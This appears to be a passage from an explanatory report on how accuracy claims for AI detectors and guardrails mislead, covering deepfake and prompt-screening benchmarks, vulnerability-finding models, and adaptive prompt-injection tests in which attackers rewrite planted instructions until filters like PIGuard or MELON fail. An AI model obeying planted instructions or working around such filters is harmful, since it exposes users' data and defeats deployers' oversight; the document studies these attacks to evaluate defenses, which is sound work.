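The Commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The vote was 3-0. The FTC announced that Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of any AI-content detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, the order also covers detectors of AI images and video, lasts 20 years, and requires Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

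### Public benchmarks and new material

A mismatch is easy to see between research abstracts and marketing copy, but harder to see when the test items look like the ones a deployer will receive.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. About 1,300 of the test prompts came from public collections, and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. WildGuard-7B, from the research institute Allen AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

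These accuracies come from two sets with different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the different mixes don't explain its drop in accuracy.

Chance doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between the public and new prompts either, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about eight percentage points. But Young wrote the new prompts for the study and may have favored styles of attack that seemed likely to work, so they could be harder than the public ones. Or the developers may have trained their classifiers on the public prompts, which Young suspects but can't prove.

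Young recommends judging such classifiers by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that standard, falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts. A detector that flagged requests at random would be just as accurate on new prompts as on old ones, so a small drop is useful only if the detector was accurate to begin with.

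Such drops are partly due to how researchers usually test classifiers. They pool several datasets, train on most of the items and test on the rest, so the test items come from the same sources as the training items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared this method with holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The usual method gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher, depending on the language model behind the classifier.

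The same experiments suggest why, since a classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If one dataset holds mostly attacks and another mostly ordinary questions, a detector can score well by learning quirks of each dataset that won't appear in a deployer's traffic.

Deepfake detectors also perform worse on images, video and audio that people actually share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and ran publicly available detectors on them. Average AUROC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets developers had originally used to test the detectors. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so a detector that started near 1 and lost half would do about as well as guessing.

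Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy on that benchmark, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were well below the vendors' marketing claims.

Some of the loss in accuracy on new material was avoidable. The benchmark's creators fine-tuned three public models and got between 61% and 69% accuracy, against 82% for the best commercial detector. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports 81% after tuning one of the same simple approaches more carefully, though that detector still got about one item in five wrong. A bad result on new material may therefore reflect poor tuning as well as hard material.

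New methods of making fakes may alone be enough to make detectors perform poorly. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent tools, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 0.60. These images had never circulated online, so the results are weaker evidence of how detectors would perform on images a newsroom receives.

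The most recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 600 AI-generated or edited images found through news reports, fact-checks and social posts, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes a detector catches and the share of genuine photographs it correctly identifies as genuine. All ten purpose-built image detectors scored lower on this test than their average across eight earlier benchmarks. The team had trained two of the ten itself, and the better of these, PE-518, fell from an average of 95.0% to 60.6%.

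Nearly all of PE-518's errors were missed fakes. At the standard threshold of 0.5, it flagged 1.7% of the real photographs and caught 23% of the fakes. None of the ten detectors caught more than 38%. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes but wouldn't have restored the earlier performance, since AUROC also fell for all ten, by between 7 and 45 points.

General-purpose AI models averaged 73% balanced accuracy on the same images, against 58% for the image detectors. Some of that advantage came from clues around the picture, such as captions and watermarks. When the researchers cropped these clues out of 126 images, the general-purpose models' average detection rate on those images fell by 13 points. News coverage may also have exposed some models to the fakes before the test.

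The collection has its own bias, because it contains only fakes that somebody had exposed. Fact-checkers may pay most attention to convincing fakes, which would make the test harder than ordinary traffic. But the test also leaves out the fakes that fooled everyone, which would make it easier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 23% isn't a reliable forecast of what PE-518 would catch elsewhere, though it is good evidence that the 95% doesn't carry over.

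### How many threats, and who counted them

The reliability of a detection rate depends on the number of threats in the test. The 98% in the worked example comes from 100 attacks, and the other 999,900 requests don't make it more reliable.

Accuracy figures that don't come from the seller can be hard to find. Young left out the commercial screening services of OpenAI and Anthropic because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Customers of such services may have only the company's own numbers, and the company decides which to publish.

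A model that searches code for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, is a detector, and each sound piece of code it reports as flawed is a false alarm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic limited access to the model to about 50 organizations under an initiative called Project Glasswing.

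Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. Khlaaf added that withholding the model made it harder for outside experts to validate the claims. In the same article, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, another commentator, Ajder, disagreed, saying, "I don't see this as security theatre." Ajder thought the claims appeared substantial.

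In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly. They were impressed that its security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. But that figure measures agreement about how serious the flaws were, not how often the model flagged sound code. Schneier and Lie wrote that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that programmers have already fixed.

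Anthropic then published much of what the critics had asked for. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% real, but only 62.4% both real and of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities by November 2 and confirmed 94.2%.

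The 94.2% is a precision, not a false-alarm rate in the sense used here. Calculating that rate would require a count of all the sound pieces of code the model examined, and code has no obvious unit to count. Precision is probably more useful to the volunteers who have to read the reports. By that measure, Mythos and its sister models do far better than the filter with 205 alarms per attack.

It is less clear whether the figure applies to unreviewed findings. The models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and the firms had left more than 31,000 of them unreviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so the rest may contain a higher or lower share of mistakes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that a confirmed finding may duplicate a known flaw or be one that the software's maintainers won't fix. Anthropic calls the number only one proxy for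 impact and considers the count of fixes, which stood at 629, more reliable.

An accuracy figure can change greatly depending on what counts as correct. Anthropic's Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers confirmed one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. But curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on the blog daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the same report described about twenty bugs with "barely any false positives", and presumed that the threshold for certainty had been high. Accuracy was therefore one in five for vulnerabilities but, by his account, close to perfect for bugs. Five findings are too few to say much about Mythos in general.

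In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the data "fishy" because so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic still withheld the details. Anthropic's reason was that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix helps attackers. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret for a time, but it doesn't apply to totals and error rates.

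Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, counted 247 findings marked withdrawn or duplicate and 202 marked fixed, and questioned the 91.4% precision Anthropic was reporting at the time. These counts are weak evidence against that figure, because Anthropic also withdraws entries when it edits their details or when somebody else already knew of the flaw. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more telling. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

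Neither side could say how many vulnerabilities the models had missed. To estimate that, testers would need code with flaws that they already knew about but the model had no information about, much as covert testers at an airport need to know which bags hold the mock bombs.

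## Testing against attackers who adapt

When a filter blocks an attacker's message, the attacker can rewrite it and send it again. A *static test* runs a detector on a fixed list of known attacks, so it doesn't include these rewritten messages. In an *adaptive test*, the attacker studies the defense and changes the attack to get past it.

### Yesterday's attacks

Attacks on a fixed list are usually there because they worked against an earlier system. Developers of new detectors can read the list too, and some train on similar examples, as PIGuard's developers did with the format of the BIPIA benchmark. A low attack success rate on the list shows that a detector handles attacks people already know about. This is useful because some real attackers copy old attacks, and a static test takes little effort to run and repeat. But it doesn't measure how well the detector handles an attacker who tries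 it first and then writes the attack.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, states that its simulated attacker uses six types of attack, gets no feedback from the detector and never adapts its attacks. *BrowseSafe++*, by contrast, has an adaptive version that first tries the planted instruction as written and, if the agent ignores it, revises the instruction based on the agent's response.

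Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. This is realistic for many AI detectors, because anyone can download PIGuard or Prompt Guard and practice attacks on a private copy. Even when a detector is secret, attackers can learn about it from what it blocks. A deployer who expects determined attackers therefore needs to know how well the detector performs against someone who knows how it works.

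*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how image-recognition researchers had reached the same conclusion years earlier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye published a paper whose title warned that one group of defenses gave "a false sense of security". Variants of simple, known attacks kept defeating defenses from leading conferences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect it against new ones. Meaningful protection came only from generating new attacks against the classifier during training, and it covered only the kinds of attack used there.

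### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has overlooked these lessons. In October 2025 the 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, retested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get answers a model is supposed to refuse). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive testing the rate was above 90% for most of the defenses.

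Six of the defenses are detectors. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are classifiers that screen text. MELON and Data Sentinel run a hidden check and flag text that seems to have changed what the model does. The remaining defenses rely on carefully worded instructions to the model or on extra training.

The team tested five of the detectors on AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks that Liu also used. These are the results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

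| Detector | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The median covers only the scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

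PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the static attack, so a deployer could have spotted their weakness without an adaptive test. PIGuard and MELON are more troubling because both had a perfect score on the static attack, yet the adaptive attacker still succeeded in most scenarios.

The static attack was even less informative when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, because it failed every time, even with no defense. A vendor could have tested any product with that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. Adaptive attacks on the same model succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% to 81% of the time with one.

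PIGuard made attacks harder. The attacker needed a median of 46 tries rather than 13 and never succeeded in 29% of scenarios. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from flagging many inputs, whether malicious or not, which would fit the 59.8% false-alarm rate that Liu measured on harmless agent tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such resistance would survive if somebody tuned the detectors to a false-alarm rate that users would accept.

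Data Sentinel's developers had already tried some adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses. In the retest, the attacker got the protected model to do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. So when a vendor reports "adaptive" testing, it also matters how hard the attacker tried.

### What the attackers had to work with

In the tests of the four classifiers, the automated attacker saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after every try. Many real attackers would see only whether the attack worked. The MELON results give some idea of how much inside knowledge helps. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker succeeded in 95% of scenarios with full knowledge of the defense, and still succeeded in 76% without being told about it.

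The attacker also had up to 800 tries per scenario, though success mostly leveled off after 100 to 200. A scenario counted as a success if any try worked, whereas the static figure came from a single standard attack. The gap between the two columns therefore reflects the extra tries as well as the adaptation. These effects are hard to separate for a classifier like PIGuard, which should give the same text the same score each time, so extra tries help only an attacker who changes the text.

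Nasr and colleagues deliberately set generous limits for their attacks because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, rather than how much effort it would take. Their 90% figure therefore means that a well-equipped attacker with hundreds of tries would probably succeed. It doesn't predict the share of real attacks that would get through. The researchers still think detectors are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers, though they found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem.

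They also warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. They tested each defense the way its original paper did, so the tasks, the attacks and even the definition of success vary. A buyer shouldn't use the results to rank the defenses. Even on AgentDojo, where the tasks were shared, each figure comes from about 80 scenarios, so chance alone gives PIGuard's 71% a margin of error of about ten points. The automated attacker's results also varied a good deal between runs.

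### What 500 people found

Over 500 people took part in the human half of the study, a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked AgentDojo scenarios through a web page and could watch what the agent did. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was in place. Every challenge had at least one successful attacker.

People collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated attacker tried, while the automated attacker broke 69%. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the automated attacker attempted once. But the best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%, which is still slightly better than the automated attacker.

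The same competition can make a defense look strong or useless, depending on the metric. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent from 11.1% to 0.4%. A vendor could accurately report that MELON stopped 99.6% of attempts by human attackers, even though they broke every scenario.

The share of successful submissions is also an unreliable measure. In the PromptGuard challenge, it was higher with the detector than without it for five of the six models. This is probably because different people entered the two versions, or because attackers had more practice by the time they reached the defended one. Beginners also send many hopeless submissions, which lowers the rate without making the system safer against experts.

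Human testing can miss weaknesses too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against classifiers that human testers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours.

### Later tests

Other teams have since found a similar gap, though often a smaller one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON or a specially trained model called MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The researchers were proposing a rival defense, so they had a reason to make the existing ones look weak. On *PIArena* (2026), a testing platform, adaptive attacks also succeeded much more often than static ones against nearly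 all the defenses tested. In an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adaptive attacks got past each of eight defenses more than half the time.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard cut static attack success to zero on every model tested, but that adaptive attacks restored some success against most defenses that had stopped the static attack. In a few cases, the adaptive attacks did worse than the static one because the benchmark requires every new attack to differ from the old ones, which prevents its attacker from reusing one that already works. A real attacker who knows the defense can reuse it, so their success rate should be at least as high as that of the best known static attack. A lower adaptive figure indicates that the test's attacker was restricted or weak.

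### Defenses that held

Some defenses have survived adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups, using an automated attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds to try to make a model reveal secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a filter, written in ordinary code, that checked each response before the user saw it and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The filter is also a detector, but guarding a few known secrets is a much narrower task than recognizing every malicious instruction someone might write.

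Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do, so that security depends less on recognizing attacks. The defense Progent checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules, but ordinary code enforces them from outside the agent. If the rules don't allow the agent to send money, a planted instruction to send money fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

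Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on three groups of AgentDojo tasks in June 2026. They ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results:

| Tasks | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (office chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
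| Workspace (email, calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut mean attack success to about a sixth. On average, the adaptive attack did no better against it than the standard one, whereas it did better against PIGuard and MELON. This agrees with the original Progent paper, which reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

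The evidence is thin, however. Narisetty and colleagues used one small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a single handwritten attack template that they didn't refine through repeated trials. They suspect that their changes to the attack also made the agent less likely to obey it. If so, the 2.6% is low mainly because the attack was weak. An attacker who could choose the better attack for each group of tasks would have averaged 4.8%. The workspace tasks couldn't test Progent, since the agent ignored every planted instruction there even without a defense.

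With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle, but they openly acknowledge these limits and describe the result as consistent with their hypothesis, not as proof of it.

Such defenses should also do better because of how they are built. Two of them, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from. According to *AutoDojo*, an attacker can't beat them merely by rewording a planted instruction if their rules are specified correctly. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because these systems plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The team's finding about 12 defenses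 therefore doesn't extend to every defense.

Planning everything in advance doesn't suit a task like "read this email and do what it asks", where the right action depends on the untrusted text. Controls on actions also don't stop a planted instruction that only makes the agent write a misleading summary.

### One try or a hundred

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker facing a filter that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries, and about a 63% chance in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

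When tries aren't independent, the formula can be wrong in either direction. If one of 100 agents obeys every planted instruction and the other 99 obey none, an attack on an agent chosen at random has a 1% chance of working. After a hundred tries against that same agent, the chance that at least one has worked is still 1%, because they all work or all fail. The formula would overestimate the danger in this case. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on each new try, so the formula would underestimate the danger.

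Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, show the first kind of error:

| Tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten tries but badly for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. A deployer should therefore ask for an attack success rate measured over many tries instead of a calculated one. The single-try rate alone would be a poor guide, since the success rate rose from 4.7% for one try to 63% for 100.

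Some AI companies now publish both kinds of figure in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) includes a benchmark of 1,804 static attacks, selected from public competitions because they had worked on several models. An attacker's probability of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one try, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen.

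The card also reports a test with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 scenarios. With the detectors on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, about 39 of the 40 scenarios would have had at least one success, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

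A company could summarize that last result as 2% or as 45%. The lower figure is more relevant if an attacker gets only one try, and the higher one if the attacker can keep trying. On the fixed list's coding scenarios, fifteen tries without the detectors succeeded only 0.3% of the time, whereas 9.26% of Shade's single tries succeeded. The scenarios differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

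Anthropic points out that the Shade test favors the attacker, which has practiced on the test scenarios and can fail 199 times without consequences. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and may be caught after repeated failures. The test also favors the defender in one respect, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and didn't retrain it for Fable 5.1.

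According to the card, an attacker can also spread tries across many targets by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading those inboxes obey the email 1% of the time on average, the expected number that obey is ten, whether or not the tries are independent. Limiting tries per user would do little to prevent this.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first try and 78.6% worked by the 200th. With safeguards on, 57.1% worked by the 200th. The coding result is therefore not a reliable guide for a deployer whose agent clicks through web pages.

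An adaptive attacker's measured success rate can change even for the same model and the same kind of task. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that, without the extra detectors, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts and broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios. The September card gives 2.68% and 27 of 40 for Opus 5 in the same configuration. It corrects an error in some earlier runs, but those were labeled "without thinking", and both sets of figures come from runs with thinking. A stronger version of Shade or a change in the scenarios could explain the increase. A deployer who chose Opus 5 because of the July figures would have had reason to reconsider within six weeks.

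## Why weak accuracy claims sell

A vendor who runs an adaptive test usually gets a worse number to advertise than a competitor who runs only a static one. PIGuard's developers could truthfully quote an attack success rate of either 0%, from the static attack on AgentDojo, or 71%, from the adaptive one. A buyer who doesn't know how the tests differ will prefer the product advertised at 0%, so the more careful vendor may lose the sale.

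The economist George Akerlof explained this kind of market in 1970 with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are good and buyers don't, so the bad cars, or "lemons", drive out the good ones.

### The lemons model

Suppose vendors offer three grades of detector in equal numbers. A detector's worth is the loss it saves a typical buyer in a year.

| Grade | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the vendor |
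|---|---|---|
| Excellent | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Fair | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Poor | $20,000 | $10,000 |

If buyers could tell the grades apart, all three would sell, each at a price between its cost and its worth. But every vendor advertises 99% accuracy, so a buyer will pay at most the average worth, $60,000. At that price the vendors of excellent detectors lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave or build something cheaper. The remaining detectors are worth $40,000 on average, which is less than a fair detector costs its vendor, so the vendors of fair detectors leave too. Only poor detectors are left, and they sell for $20,000 or less.

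Buyers don't overpay in the end, but those who would gladly pay $100,000 for a detector that costs $70,000 can't find one.

Excellent detectors would stay on the market if they made up at least half of it and the rest were evenly split, because the average detector would then be worth at least $70,000. The collapse also depends on buyers eventually learning the average quality of what is on sale. Car buyers learn it because lemons break down, but detector buyers may not, because misses often go unnoticed. They could go on paying $60,000 for detectors worth $20,000.

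Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* applied the model to security products in 2007. His example was the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that the stick had no self-destruct feature and didn't even encrypt the data. Schneier, an encryption expert, admitted he couldn't tell whether a rival company's stick was any better.

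By one account, more than a hundred firewalls competed around 1990, and the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy users. Reviewers compared what they could easily measure, such as how many known attacks an intrusion detector had on file. A score on a static test is appealing in much the same way, because it is easy to measure.

One reader of the essay objected in a comment that software companies, unlike someone selling a used car, depend on repeat customers and would soon get a bad reputation if they sold lemons. That is probably true of faults that customers notice, but with a detector those are mostly false alarms. A vendor can protect its reputation by setting a high threshold, which reduces false alarms but lets more threats through.

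### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge University security engineer Ross Anderson, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In *The Threat*, Anderson wrote that things break "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure". The 2001 paper uses cash machines as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. A comparison of four countries can't rule out other causes, but it shows that spending more doesn't guarantee better protection.

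The people who sell or choose a detector for AI systems often don't bear the loss when it fails. If a text detector wrongly flags an essay, the student faces the accusation and the vendor keeps its subscription revenue. If a filter misses a planted instruction and an agent leaks a customer's records, much of the harm falls on the customer, who didn't choose the filter.

Meanwhile, several parties can gain from a high figure without anyone lying:

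- The vendor makes the sale.
- The purchasing manager has a defense if something goes wrong. Anderson wrote that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre from big suppliers, because doing so lowers their risk of being fired, and that corporate lawyers praise this as "due diligence".
- A testing lab that the vendor pays can expect more work if its customers like the results. An AI lab can use a high figure to reassure customers and officials about a new model.
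- A regulator can present the figure as evidence that its oversight works. The TSA had such a motive when it sent the budget office the airport teams' detection rates.

Anderson saw the testing-lab problem in official security evaluations. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. A later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, made vendors pay for the evaluations, which let them shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the newer approach and found none satisfactory, though disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

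### When sellers don't know either

Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Grigg (2008) objected in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security usually don't, and that the buyer's ignorance doesn't imply that the seller is any better informed. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the maker can easily find out whether it prevents burglaries. They could hire a burglar to test it, but that burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and another burglar would try something else.

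When neither side can measure quality, both rely on signals, which are visible facts that stand in for it. Grigg took this idea from the economist Michael Spence, who studied hiring. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they look at degrees. A degree is informative if productive people find it easier to get one, even if they learn nothing useful from it. By that standard, a high accuracy figure is a poor signal, because a vendor with a bad detector can get one by choosing an easy test.

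Grigg then explained why security buyers copy each other. After a break-in, the bad publicity can cost a company more than the theft, and competitors add to it by pointing out that they had a product the victim lacked. So the safest purchase is whatever everyone else has. Once an industry settles on "best practices", a company that departs from them invites blame, even if its choice is more secure.

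The three accounts lead to different expectations and different remedies:

| Account | What to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lemons | Good vendors leave or cut quality | Help buyers tell products apart, with independent tests or warranties |
| Anderson's incentives | Weak protection wherever outsiders bear the loss, even if everyone knows the quality | Make whoever could prevent the loss pay for it |
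| Grigg's signals | Buyers copy each other and keep products that experts criticize | Measure security better, blame victims less and share information about failures |

Grigg offered anecdotes rather than data, and knew of no study that had tested whether sellers or buyers were well informed. Some suppliers of AI detectors had access to evidence that their product was weak, and others did not. Workado could have known that its detector did badly on ordinary text, because the students who built the model had published the results. Data Sentinel's developers had tried adaptive attacks and found almost no misses, so they probably believed in their defense, which Nasr and colleagues later broke.

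The burglar alarm comparison is also partly misleading, because a tester can attack a private copy of a filter thousands of times without harming anyone. Such tests can show that a filter is weak, though they won't predict how often real attackers will try or succeed. If a vendor pays for a serious adaptive test and keeps the result private, the vendor knows more than the buyer, which creates a market for lemons. Grigg would still consider that an improvement over a market in which neither side knows how well the filter works.

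### How vendors sell AI guardrails

Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes how a company might come to buy a guardrail, a detector that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs. The head of security hears about prompt injection and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and gets them to produce hate speech or bad advice. Alarmed, the head of security asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost every attack.

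Schulhoff runs the prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt and worked on the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. He calls the sales example "somewhat speculative" and gives no data on how often sales go this way, so it is best read as a practitioner's argument. He mainly argues that the demonstration proves very little. Automated attacks succeed against every current model, so the tool would have alarmed any customer, and the success of its attacks is no evidence that the guardrail works. The vendor's 99% figure typically comes from a static test.

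Schulhoff also reports that people in the industry told him they doubted the products and complained of misleading evaluations, including tests done only in English. If they are typical, some sellers know more than their customers, as in Akerlof's model. But Schulhoff chose whom to quote, and he sells courses and red-team services that compete with these products for budgets.

He concludes that guardrails "don't work" and probably make buyers overconfident, although he allows that narrow ones, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors, may be useful. The best evidence against his broader claim comes from companies that build detectors. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, its detectors stopped more than three quarters of the automated attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A builder can fairly argue that such detectors are worth having, even if a patient attacker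 still gets through.

Schulhoff answers that even guardrails that took a bit longer to break didn't discourage people in his live competitions. But contestants expect to fail many times and have little to lose, whereas a real attacker may lose an account or get caught.

A buyer can't learn much about another company's filter from Anthropic's results. Anthropic also has more reason than most vendors to find its detectors' weaknesses, because it runs them on its own models and suffers some of the damage when they fail. A buyer can get better evidence by asking the vendor to test its guardrail with its own attack tool. Schulhoff expects the guardrail to break, but the buyer would still learn how many tries it took, which is more than they can learn from the original demonstration.

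### Certification

Experts can help buyers by certifying good products. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs the site offered to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. By these measures, 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and it also appeared among sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

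A TRUSTe seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. But 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites. Dishonest sites have a lot to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe made this easy by relying mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The company charged sites up to $7,999 a year, had reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years, and concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

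TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the scheme attracted worse sites than average. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in the paper that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

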